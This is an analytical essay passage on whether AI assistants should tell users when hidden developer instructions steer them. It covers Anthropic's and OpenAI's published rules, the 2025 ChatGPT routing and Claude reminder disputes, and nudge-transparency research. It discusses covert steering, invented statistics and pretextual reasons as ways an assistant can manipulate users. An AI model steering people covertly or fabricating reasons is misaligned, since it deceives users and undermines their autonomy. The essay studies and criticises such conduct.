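AI developers publish general rules about steering, but they rarely tell users when a particular reply follows one. In long public documents about how their models should behave, OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid manipulation and say they want their models to care about users' wellbeing. Neither company promises to tell users when an instruction they can't see has shaped a reply. In 2025, the companies' practices ranged from showing a conspicuous pop-up to adding instructions to conversations without users' knowledge.

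### Anthropic's rule about influence

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from training the model on a simple list. Anthropic explains its reasons at length in the new text because it thinks explanations are more likely to produce good values in training.

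*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) prohibits Claude from influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It allows Claude to appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds, as a rule of thumb, that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

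Anthropic's rule resembles the publicity principle because it concerns willingness to disclose, not whether anyone discloses or notices the influence. But Thaler and Sunstein apply their principle to a policy and its author, while Anthropic applies its rule to each act of influence and leaves the judgment to the model. Anthropic's rule is therefore stricter in one respect. A developer might defend its late-night policy as a whole, but Claude would also have to consider the phrase "keeping your options open" by itself.

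The rule is also weaker because a model can't disclose an influence it doesn't detect in itself. The rule also wouldn't stop a model from steering people toward sleep if the model judged that acceptable.

Anthropic's honesty rules are more useful against the worst parts of the 2 a.m. reply. Anthropic counts misleading framing and selective emphasis as deception and rules out white lies. Claude may phrase things kindly, but leaving out the notice deadline to keep the user calm would create a false impression. Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, which would allow Claude to mention tiredness openly.

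A business that builds on Claude can give it confidential instructions. Claude may decline to share them but should not lie about them. If a user asks about a hidden late-night rule, for example, Claude might refuse to reveal it but should not deny that it exists.

### What OpenAI allows a developer to hide

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised five times between September 2025 and October 2026. In the latest revision, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The rules quoted here come from the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from the same autumn as the disputes over hidden steering. OpenAI may have reworded them since.

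OpenAI's rule "Don't have an agenda" forbids the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". The rule applies whether or not the user knows about the steering, so it is not a transparency test.

The words "of its own" leave a large gap, though, because the late-night rule is the developer's agenda and the assistant is supposed to follow the developer's instructions. OpenAI gives a similar example of a developer telling the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. It notes that the user may not know about this instruction, and says it generally gives developers wide latitude to customise behaviour this way, although its usage policies forbid some intentional deception.

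Under another OpenAI rule, unless explicitly instructed otherwise, the assistant must not covertly pursue goals that materially affect its replies without "disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level". This resembles Hansen and Jespersen's requirement of consent for non-transparent type 2 nudges, but they require consent from the person nudged, while OpenAI's rule may let the developer consent on the user's behalf.

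How far a developer can hide an instruction also depends on whether it marks the instruction as confidential. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether it may use the word, the model should admit that it can't, but if the instruction is marked as strictly confidential, the model should refuse to answer. So the user at 2 a.m. could find out about a late-night rule by asking, provided the rule wasn't marked confidential and the model followed the Spec. That comes close to Bovens's in-principle token transparency, but the developer can remove it by marking the rule as strictly confidential.

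By default, the assistant also may not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, such as the notice deadline. However, this rule has "user" authority, so developers can override it with explicit instructions.

### Care without white lies

OpenAI's honesty rules also cover comforting answers. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model may offer sympathy and advice about rebuilding trust, but it must not tell him that she will surely forgive him.

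The approved answer to a user who wonders whether to leave a boyfriend begins, "Only you can decide what's right for you", and then asks when things started to change. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new section on people's ties to the wider world, which tells the model not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. This section has the highest level of authority, so developers can't override it. The same update extended the self-harm guidance to delusions and mania, where the model should acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs.

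A tutoring example is closer to the late-night rule. The developer tells the model to give a ninth-grade student hints about an algebra problem but not the solution. When the student asks for the full solution, the model's approved reply is to suggest solving the problem together and ask the student for an idea, without mentioning the developer's instruction. The student can easily see that the model is holding back the answer, and can probably guess why. Someone given an ordinary list of options has no such clue that an instruction determined the order.

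OpenAI also forbids the assistant to adopt raising the company's revenue as its own goal. If a free-plan user says money is tight and needs only light help, the assistant should say the free plan may be enough. This rule limits steering for the company's gain, but users can't learn from it which conversational habits the company has tested for their effect on return visits.

For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI promises people "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, and further transparency when it changes that behaviour significantly, for example through system messages. This resembles type transparency. OpenAI encourages businesses that use its models to do the same but does not require it, and points out that users can always switch to its own products. The option to switch is little help to people who don't know that the product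 they are using has a hidden rule.

### Google, Meta and xAI

By the end of 2025, none of Google, Meta or xAI had published a close equivalent of Anthropic's rule about influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing. In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks. That framework covers models powerful enough to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, so Gemini users can't learn from it when a reply contains a nudge. Google's public guidelines for the Gemini app dealt mainly with harmful content.

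Meta had detailed internal rules for its chatbots, but the public learned from a document leaked in August 2025 that the rules had permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages. Journalists' questions prompted the change, which supports Luban's view that officials make more defensible policies if they expect publicity.

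Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing system prompts for its assistant Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A prompt it published later told Grok not to mention its instructions unless the user explicitly asked for them, so users who didn't ask would have to find the published file to read them.

### ChatGPT's break reminders

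OpenAI announced its break reminders on 4 August 2025. It said it would keep adjusting when and how they appeared, but did not say how long a session had to last to trigger one. The policy was public in outline, and users could recognise every reminder because it appeared as a separate pop-up.

OpenAI's reminders easily pass Hansen and Jespersen's transparency test because they openly suggest taking a break. OpenAI could make them slightly more transparent by publishing the time limit that triggers them, though users can recognise the nudge without knowing the limit.

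The same announcement covered ChatGPT's approach to personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner. The company disclosed the kind of influence but did not label individual replies. A user who asks for a verdict and gets a question back can see that ChatGPT is avoiding an answer. It is harder to tell whether its selection or ordering of pros and cons favours one choice.

### Moving a sensitive message to another model

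On 2 September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. By the end of the month, people who had selected GPT-4o, an older model that many of them found warmer, were complaining that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a different model. They objected that they had paid for a choice of model and that nobody had told them when ChatGPT switched models. Some said harmless emotional messages had triggered a switch.

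Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied publicly that the switches between models were temporary and affected single messages. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI had announced the policy and was willing to defend it, but users could not recognise each switch from ChatGPT's response alone.

On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, with guidance from mental health experts. The company said this model now handled signs of distress as well as its slower reasoning model, so ChatGPT would send it sensitive messages when users had chosen GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning. It repeated that ChatGPT would "tell users which model is active when asked".

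In principle, users can discover a switch from that answer. But the system routes each message separately, so a correct answer about the active model may still leave users unsure which model wrote the earlier advice. A small label under every rerouted reply would avoid that problem.

Users also can't tell from the model's name how its answer differs from the one they would otherwise have received. A person in distress might get a calmer reply, a suggestion to call somebody, or a less affectionate tone.

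OpenAI retired both GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so the complaint that ChatGPT replaces a user's chosen GPT-4o for one message no longer applies. In its model release notes up to November 2026, OpenAI has not named the model that now receives such messages.

### Instructions added to long Claude conversations

In August 2025, Claude users began reporting that the assistant became colder or more critical in long conversations. Some traced the change to a reminder they had not written, which Claude mentioned in its displayed reasoning. Anthropic's software was adding the reminder to the end of users' messages, and it was visible to Claude but not to the users.

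According to copies that users circulated, the reminder told Claude to avoid flattery, judge ideas critically and watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. If Claude noticed any, it was to share its concerns openly and avoid reinforcing the related beliefs. Users complained that the reminder made Claude treat fiction, enthusiasm or unusual ideas as possible symptoms. Some said Claude had responded to the reminder as if they had typed it.

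Much of the guidance was public. Anthropic had included similar instructions in the system prompt for its Claude apps, whose text it has published since August 2024. Someone who had read the prompt could have learned that Claude was supposed to watch for these signs, but would not have known that extra instructions might arrive later in the conversation.

In its system prompts from autumn 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it might add reminders to a user's message, telling Claude that this was because it might forget its instructions over a long conversation. This gave the public some type transparency, but users could not tell from the chat window when Anthropic had added a reminder.

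If Claude had said, "I'm worried about how certain you sound," the visible reply would have been quite transparent, because the user would have known Claude's concern and what it wanted them to reconsider. But they still would not have known that Anthropic had just prompted the model to look for a problem. That matters because a worried remark seems more personal if the user thinks it arose only from their conversation.

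The table compares the practices at the time of the disputes and includes what Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards.

| Practice | Was the policy public? | Did the company announce the kind of influence? | Could a user see the single instance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders in ChatGPT | Yes, except for the exact trigger | Yes, on 4 August 2025 | Yes, in a separate pop-up |
| Routing of sensitive ChatGPT messages | In outline, but not the exact trigger | Yes, on 2 September 2025, before the complaints | Not from the reply alone; the user could ask which model was active |
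| Reminders in long Claude conversations | Partly: similar guidance stood in the published system prompt | Not at first; prompts from autumn 2025 mentioned the reminders | No, although Claude's displayed reasoning sometimes revealed one |

### Changes announced in 2026

OpenAI has since described several other changes that affect how ChatGPT influences people. On 22 January 2026, for example, it announced a new system prompt intended to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. The announcement did not include the prompt's text, so readers could not check which instructions were supposed to produce these effects.

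In March, OpenAI said it was reducing "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases can encourage people to keep chatting, and the closing question in the resignation case may do the same. OpenAI did not say whether the phrasing had arisen by accident or had affected how long people used ChatGPT. Users might have been less suspicious of these phrases before the announcement.

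On 29 October, OpenAI also announced that it had made GPT-6 less flattering for signed-out users and those on its Free and Go plans, according to Releasebot. For Plus and Pro subscribers, the change applied only to the model that ChatGPT can switch to once they reach their message limit. A subscriber could get more flattering answers before reaching the limit than after it on the same day. OpenAI disclosed the difference, but someone who sees only the chat might take a less flattering answer as a judgment of their work.

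OpenAI's automatic treatment of teenagers is a more deliberate case of steering for wellbeing. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, as OpenAI summarises them, the model should offer safer alternatives and encourage help from trusted adults when serious risks arise. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version of ChatGPT with features to promote healthy use and more controls for parents. ChatGPT automatically gives people this version if they state an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18.

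OpenAI's policy of treating users differently when its system classifies them as teenagers has type transparency, because the company has announced both the special treatment and its purpose. But an adult misclassified as a teenager may not think to read an announcement about teenagers.

### What published rules leave out

Outsiders can still hold a company to the rules it makes public. OpenAI has dedicated the Model Spec to the public domain and keeps its source in a public repository, so a researcher can compare versions and ask why a rule has disappeared. The company publishes the latest version online, though it does not write a blog post about every update. This works somewhat like the public register of nudges that Ivanković and Engelen want for governments.

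The published rules describe how developers intend a model to behave, which may differ from what it does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target and says the company's models do not yet follow it perfectly. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Users can therefore encounter a habit, such as Claude's bedtime advice, that no published rule would lead them to expect.

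AI developers' public documents are incomplete. OpenAI says that its public Model Spec is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends but may not include every detail. OpenAI may also insert system messages that neither users nor businesses using its models can see. Publishing the full system prompt would reveal more, but not the text that software adds later or the effects of training. Anthropic's publication of its own prompt would not reveal the instructions that another business gives Claude in its product.

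The law does little to fill these gaps in disclosure. Rules such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act require notice that someone is talking to an AI, but not that the AI is steering them.

A company could disclose much more without publishing private conversations. It could list the kinds of trigger that add an instruction or change the model, state the aim of each intervention, and keep a dated record of changes. It could also label each reply that a trigger affected. For the resignation email, the label might read, "A late-night decision rule was active for this reply." The user would then know which reply to question, but would still have to work out which words the rule had changed.

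## Should an assistant disclose that it is steering for the user's wellbeing?

An assistant should usually tell users when its developer has planned to steer one of their decisions, and the most useful way is to give the real reason in the reply. It doesn't have to comment on every choice of words. When someone is in danger, it can be open about its aim without explaining its technique. These conclusions rest more on argument than on experiment, since users in the chat experiments were never told that an assistant was steering them for their own good.

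### What users gain from knowing

Disclosure treats users as people who can judge for themselves. The philosophers Hausman and Welch, whom De Marco and Douglas quote, think governments should tell people about efforts to exploit their mental weaknesses, "even if doing so undercuts their effectiveness". By that standard, a developer may not keep its late-night rule secret just because the rule works better when users don't know about it.

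Friends steer each other all the time without announcing it, which one could raise as an objection to disclosure. This comparison justifies a kind phrase that the model happens to choose, but not a hidden policy. A friend who hears about a resignation at 2 a.m. may speak slowly, ask about the boss and suggest going to bed, and nobody expects an explanation of the technique. But the friend is responding to one person, whereas the developer wrote its rule for everyone who chats at that hour.

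Disclosure also lets users correct a wrong guess about what is good for them. If the assistant says it suggests waiting because it is late, a nurse on night shifts can answer that she started work at ten. But this relies on the judgement that the suggestion is meant to protect, and an exhausted user may insist that they are fine. Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, point out that covert influence can help people do what they want on reflection. Their example is an influence that lowers someone's hunger without their noticing and so helps them avoid overeating.

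That example works because we assume the person wants to eat less, but the developer does not know whether this user wants to leave their job. Tiredness may well impair the user's judgement about the email, but it hardly stops them from knowing their working hours or remembering that they decided in March.

Finally, disclosure can expose commercial aims that a company presents as care. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational agents should meet the standard of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, who must act in the client's best interest. An assistant would have to disclose conflicts of interest, perhaps at the top of the message. For example, a platform paid by payday lenders would have to tell this to a user who asked about small-business loans. Erickson's test is whether a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised by its ownership,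 financial interests or political incentives.

Under this test, a late-night rule written purely out of concern for users would not need disclosure unless the developer also profited from users coming back the next day. Users can't tell these cases apart, so a company could avoid disclosure by classing all its steering as care. This is a good reason to disclose steering in both cases.

However, a company that mainly wants return visits could publish the same sentence about caring for users and gain trust it doesn't deserve. Outsiders could then compare its stated aim with its later conduct. In response to the worry that disclosure would undermine trust, Erickson asks whether forthcoming assistants might earn stronger trust in the long run, but he offers no evidence that they would.

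### Do people accept open steering more readily?

Surveys suggest that people prefer influences they can see, though sometimes only slightly. Felsen and colleagues asked 2,775 Americans and Canadians whether a programme for improving decisions would make them favour an employer (or, in one scenario, a credit card company) that offered it. Each person read about either an overt or a covert version. In the scenario about eating, the overt programme displayed the nutritional content of all the food in a cafeteria, while the covert one made unhealthy food harder to reach.

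Among respondents who perceived the programme as the researchers intended, the overt version was more popular in four of five scenarios. Among all respondents, the difference was significant in only three. In the eating scenario, the average rating on a nine-point scale was 6.81 for the overt version and 6.33 for the covert one, so respondents on average favoured both. Half of those who read a covert version thought it worked more on conscious than on subconscious thinking, although the text described it as subconscious.

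*American attitudes toward nudges* (Jung and Mellers, 2016) found a larger gap. It asked 800 Americans about pairs of policies with the same goal, one that changed a default and one that provided information.

| Goal | Supported the default | Supported the information |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a medical plan | 57% | 88% |
| Saving for retirement | 57% | 88% |
| Paying off the whole credit card bill | 41% | 82% |
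| Becoming an organ donor | 39% | 82% |
| Reusing hotel towels | 61% | 82% |

Respondents rated the defaults as a greater threat to their autonomy (3.36 against 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 6), which helped explain the lower support. *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2018) reports online experiments in three countries. Most participants accepted this kind of government intervention, but a substantial proportion wanted the government to provide only information, even if a nudge would work better.

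Neither Felsen and colleagues nor Jung and Mellers compared the same nudge with and without disclosure. Jung and Mellers told respondents the purpose of each default, and many still opposed the defaults. A developer therefore can't expect a notice to make a hidden nudge as popular as information. It might do better to give users information instead of the nudge, for example by telling them why it thinks they should wait.

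Felsen and colleagues suggest that where the public has no preference between overt and covert influence, policymakers may use whichever method is most effective, even if it is covert. Their respondents had no such preference about a programme to improve productivity at work. But indifference about an imagined employer is weak evidence of consent, and 2,775 strangers can't give permission on the nurse's behalf, whatever they answer on average.

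### Reasons for saying less

Every reply influences the user somehow, and an assistant can't disclose every influence because each disclosure would have its own order and tone, which would need explaining in turn. Pajmon and Strle (2024), in *The Transparency of Nudging*, favour high transparency but think it would be absurd to demand a notice with every nudge. A developer can avoid this problem by disclosing only steering that it has planned and that affects a fairly important decision. The late-night rule meets both conditions, but a habit of putting the shortest suggestion first usually doesn't.

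People may also stop reading a notice that they see every day. The trial of labels by Elangovan and colleagues can't show whether they do, because it lasted only two weeks and people pay more attention when they know that researchers will question them. A developer can reduce the problem by showing a notice only when a rule has affected a reply. A reason given within the reply is also harder to skip, because it is part of the advice.

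Disclosure may feel like pressure or provoke defiance. Arad and Rubinstein found that some participants rejected the option the government promoted, although they would have chosen it otherwise. A user who was about to go to bed might likewise send the resignation just to defy the assistant, and disclosure would then have left them worse off by their own standards.

Banerjee, Galizzi and Mourato (2023), in *Immediate backfire?*, are less worried about defiance. In their study of nudges towards sustainable food, reactance faded once they took account of people's longer-term intentions, and they argue that an initial reaction based on short-term intentions shouldn't deter policymakers. This is less reassuring for resignations, because someone who defies a food nudge can choose differently at the next meal, but a resignation email is hard to take back.

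Wording may help. Jung and Mellers found that people prone to reactance disliked nudges more when the description stressed what they personally would lose by refusing. The result was borderline, and was no longer significant when the analysis included the descriptions about society. Still, there is little downside to an assistant writing "you could read it again with fresh eyes" instead of "you'll regret this tomorrow".

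The case against disclosure is strongest when someone is in crisis. Suppose a user writes that they want to die. The assistant answers in short, calm sentences, asks whether they are safe and puts a helpline number first. Explaining that its instructions recommend short sentences would distract the user and might make its concern seem mechanical. Erickson wants a fiduciary assistant to adjust its behaviour towards someone in distress. The disclosure duty he describes covers conflicts of interest, which calm phrasing does not create.

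Even in a crisis, the assistant can be open about its aim by saying, "I want to help you stay safe tonight." The developer can publish the method beforehand, and the assistant can explain it later if the user is interested. If the user asks during the crisis whether it is following a script, it should answer briefly and truthfully, then return to the user's safety. This exception has to stay narrow and exclude people like the user with the resignation email, who is tired but not in danger. Otherwise, a developer could claim that anyone who is tired or upset would be better off not knowing.

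### The 2 a.m. reply in five versions

A developer could disclose its late-night rule in a general notice, through a setting chosen in advance, as a reason stated in the reply, in answer to a user's question, or in an explanation afterwards. The table shows how the reply might read in each case if the user had mentioned being exhausted. In every version, the assistant has already written the draft and has dropped the phrase "keeping your options open". It also mentions the notice period, because none of these disclosures would excuse hiding the deadline.

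| Form | What the user reads | Test it meets |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | On the start screen: "Late at night, this assistant may encourage you to sleep on big decisions." Under the draft: "Next steps: send it in the morning, or send it now. Check when your notice period starts." | Type transparency |
| Setting chosen in advance | "You asked me to slow you down after midnight, so I've put 'send it in the morning' first. I can drop that if you like. Check when your notice period starts." | Consent in advance, and token transparency because the reply mentions the setting |
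| Reason within the reply | "It is 2 a.m. and you said you were exhausted, so I would wait, unless your notice period means that it has to go tonight." | Epistemic transparency, if the stated reason is the real one |
| Answer on request | The same list of next steps, without the notice on the start screen. If the user asks: "Yes, I have instructions to encourage people to wait at this hour. That's why I put waiting first." | In-principle token transparency, if the answer is true |
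| Account afterwards | The same list of next steps. The next day: "Last night a late-night rule led me to put waiting first. You can switch the rule off." | Review after the event, but no token transparency when the user was choosing |

De Marco and Douglas distinguish between disclosing a nudge and people being aware of it, and between what actually happens and what could happen, which gives four kinds of transparency. The publicity principle requires only hypothetical disclosure, meaning that the developer could defend the rule. A general notice is actual disclosure, but users may not have it in mind at 2 a.m. Users can easily become aware of the rule if the assistant answers truthfully when asked. Giving a reason within the reply makes them aware of at least part of the steering without their having to ask.

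A general notice takes little effort, since the developer writes it only once. The developer may be tempted to keep it vague, because a specific notice is more likely to weaken the steering. The card that revealed the chatbot's aim had this effect in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. But users would learn almost nothing from a vague notice, such as one saying that the assistant "supports healthy habits".

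A setting is the best way to find out what users want for themselves. In the survey by Felsen and colleagues, people who wanted help with a kind of decision viewed both overt and covert programmes more favourably. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), which discusses chatbots for patients in the European Union, recommends basing suggestions on the user's own goals, as in "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?", rather than telling the patient to walk 10,000 steps a day.

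However, a user who never opens the settings has not chosen anything, and the developer's preselected option is itself a default nudge. A user who turned the rule on a year ago may have forgotten it or changed jobs, so the reply should mention the setting whenever it applies. Consent to a reminder about sleep also would not cover flattery or leaving out facts.

When the assistant gives a reason in the reply, it reveals what it has noticed about the user. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motives from what they do, warns that users may be uncomfortable with how much such a system can work out, especially if its conclusions sound critical. "You said you were exhausted" repeats the user's own words, whereas "you tend to act rashly when you're angry" could hurt even if true. Jung and Mellers found similar unease about a government website that would let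 people track their spending and bills. Only 26% of people surveyed supported it, and respondents' comments mentioned privacy and distrust of the government.

Disclosing a steering rule only when asked spares users an explanation they don't care about, but it helps only those who already suspect they are being steered. It also depends on the assistant answering truthfully, which is more likely if the rule is in the system prompt than if the model learned it in training.

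Disclosure the next day comes too late for a user who has already missed the deadline. Pajmon and Strle therefore doubt that transparency after the fact is enough to protect autonomy, though it can help the next time. Late disclosure also seems to damage trust more than early disclosure does. And a colleague could see a message about last night's resignation email on the user's screen.

These forms of disclosure work better together. The developer could announce the rule publicly, let people switch it off, and have the assistant give its reason in the reply and answer questions about it truthfully. Explaining afterwards would then mostly be useful when explaining at the time would have done harm.

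### When a reason turns a nudge into advice

"It is 2 a.m. and you said you were exhausted, so I would wait" gives the user two facts and a conclusion. The user can check both facts and see that the conclusion doesn't have to follow. The nurse and the user who decided in March can each explain why it doesn't follow for them. The original reply favoured waiting through the position of "send it in the morning", which gave them no reason to answer. The stated reasons would also give a perfectly rational agent, which Thaler and Sunstein call an Econ, something to consider.

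"I would wait" also presents the advice as an opinion. *Behavior Latticing* points out that AI systems often phrase their output authoritatively, which masks the subjective judgements behind it. In its examples for patients, *Reaching the last mile?* similarly accepts "Based on your rehab plan, it's time for your daily hand exercises", but treats an unexplained "You should do your exercises now" as manipulation.

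Giving a reason for a nudge does not turn it into advice unless that is the assistant's actual reason for making the suggestion. Suppose the late-night rule requires the assistant to suggest waiting to anyone making a big decision after midnight, and it normally cites tiredness. If a user says they have just woken up, the assistant still suggests waiting, but now because "big decisions deserve a second look". It is choosing whichever reason fits the user, and no reply from the user could change its advice. It should either withdraw the suggestion when the reason no longer applies or admit the rule: "I have instructions to raise this late at night. If you're rested, you can ignore it."

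Explaining the reason for one part of a reply does not make the rest transparent. If the assistant honestly explained its view about sleep but still called staying in the job "keeping your options open", the user could weigh the point about sleep without noticing that the phrase makes staying sound more attractive. The honest explanation might even make matters worse by leading the user to trust the whole reply.

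Some reasons are themselves manipulative. If the assistant says that most people who resign at night regret it, the user can't check the claim, and the model may have made it up. *Reaching the last mile?* lists a similar invented statistic, "90% of patients like you never skip their exercise", among its examples of manipulation. A reason can also work mainly through guilt. The same list includes telling patients that they are failing their family by skipping exercises, and a remark about what the user's children would think of the resignation could work the same way.

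Someone who is drunk, panicking or barely awake may be unable to weigh reasons, and may follow the advice because it sounds kind. For that user, a stated reason still works much like a nudge, but it is better than a hidden nudge because the user can reread the reason the next day and decide whether it was a good one.

### Joining a nudge to a question

Banerjee and John (2021), in *Nudge plus*, propose combining a nudge with something that makes people reflect, an idea that John and Stoker introduced in 2019. The reflective part can be built into the nudge, as when a fitness app reports the day's activity and asks about long-term goals, or separate, such as a pledge to eat healthily that accompanies a healthy default menu. In either case, it must actively prompt reflection rather than merely allow it. Banerjee and John say that this promises token transparency for everyone, however watchful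 they are.

A prompt to reflect does not always make a nudge transparent. A diner who pledges to eat less meat may think hard about meat without ever wondering why the vegetarian dish was preselected. Banerjee and John note that some prompts draw attention to the design of the nudge, while others lead people to consider their own preferences. Only the first kind makes the nudge token transparent, though the second can still help people decide what they want.

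Galizzi, Banerjee and Mourato (2023), in *Sustainable dietary choices improved by reflection before a nudge in an online experiment*, tested dietary interventions with 3,074 people in Britain. All the interventions increased intentions to eat sustainable food, but encouraging people to reflect on their diet before giving them a greener default worked best. Adding a pledge before the default cut the emissions from the meals people intended to order by a further 40%.

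So reflection doesn't have to weaken a nudge. But the study measured what people intended to eat, not what they ate. The pledge may also have worked as a second nudge, not only as a prompt to reflect, because someone who has just promised to eat sustainably has a reason to act consistently a minute later. Banerjee and John acknowledge the general danger that whoever designs the reflection may design it to lead to the choice they prefer.

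The closing question in the original 2 a.m. reply shows how this could happen in a chat. It asks whom the user has talked to about resigning, and almost any answer supports delay, even though the question looks like an invitation to reflect. If the user has talked to nobody, the assistant can suggest talking to someone first, and if they have talked to their partner, it can ask what the partner thought. A fair question must allow an answer that defeats the developer's aim. The assistant could write, "I put 'send it in the morning' first because it's late and you said you were exhausted. Would anything get harder for you if you waited?" If the user replied that waiting would add a month to their notice, the assistant should move "send it now" to the top.
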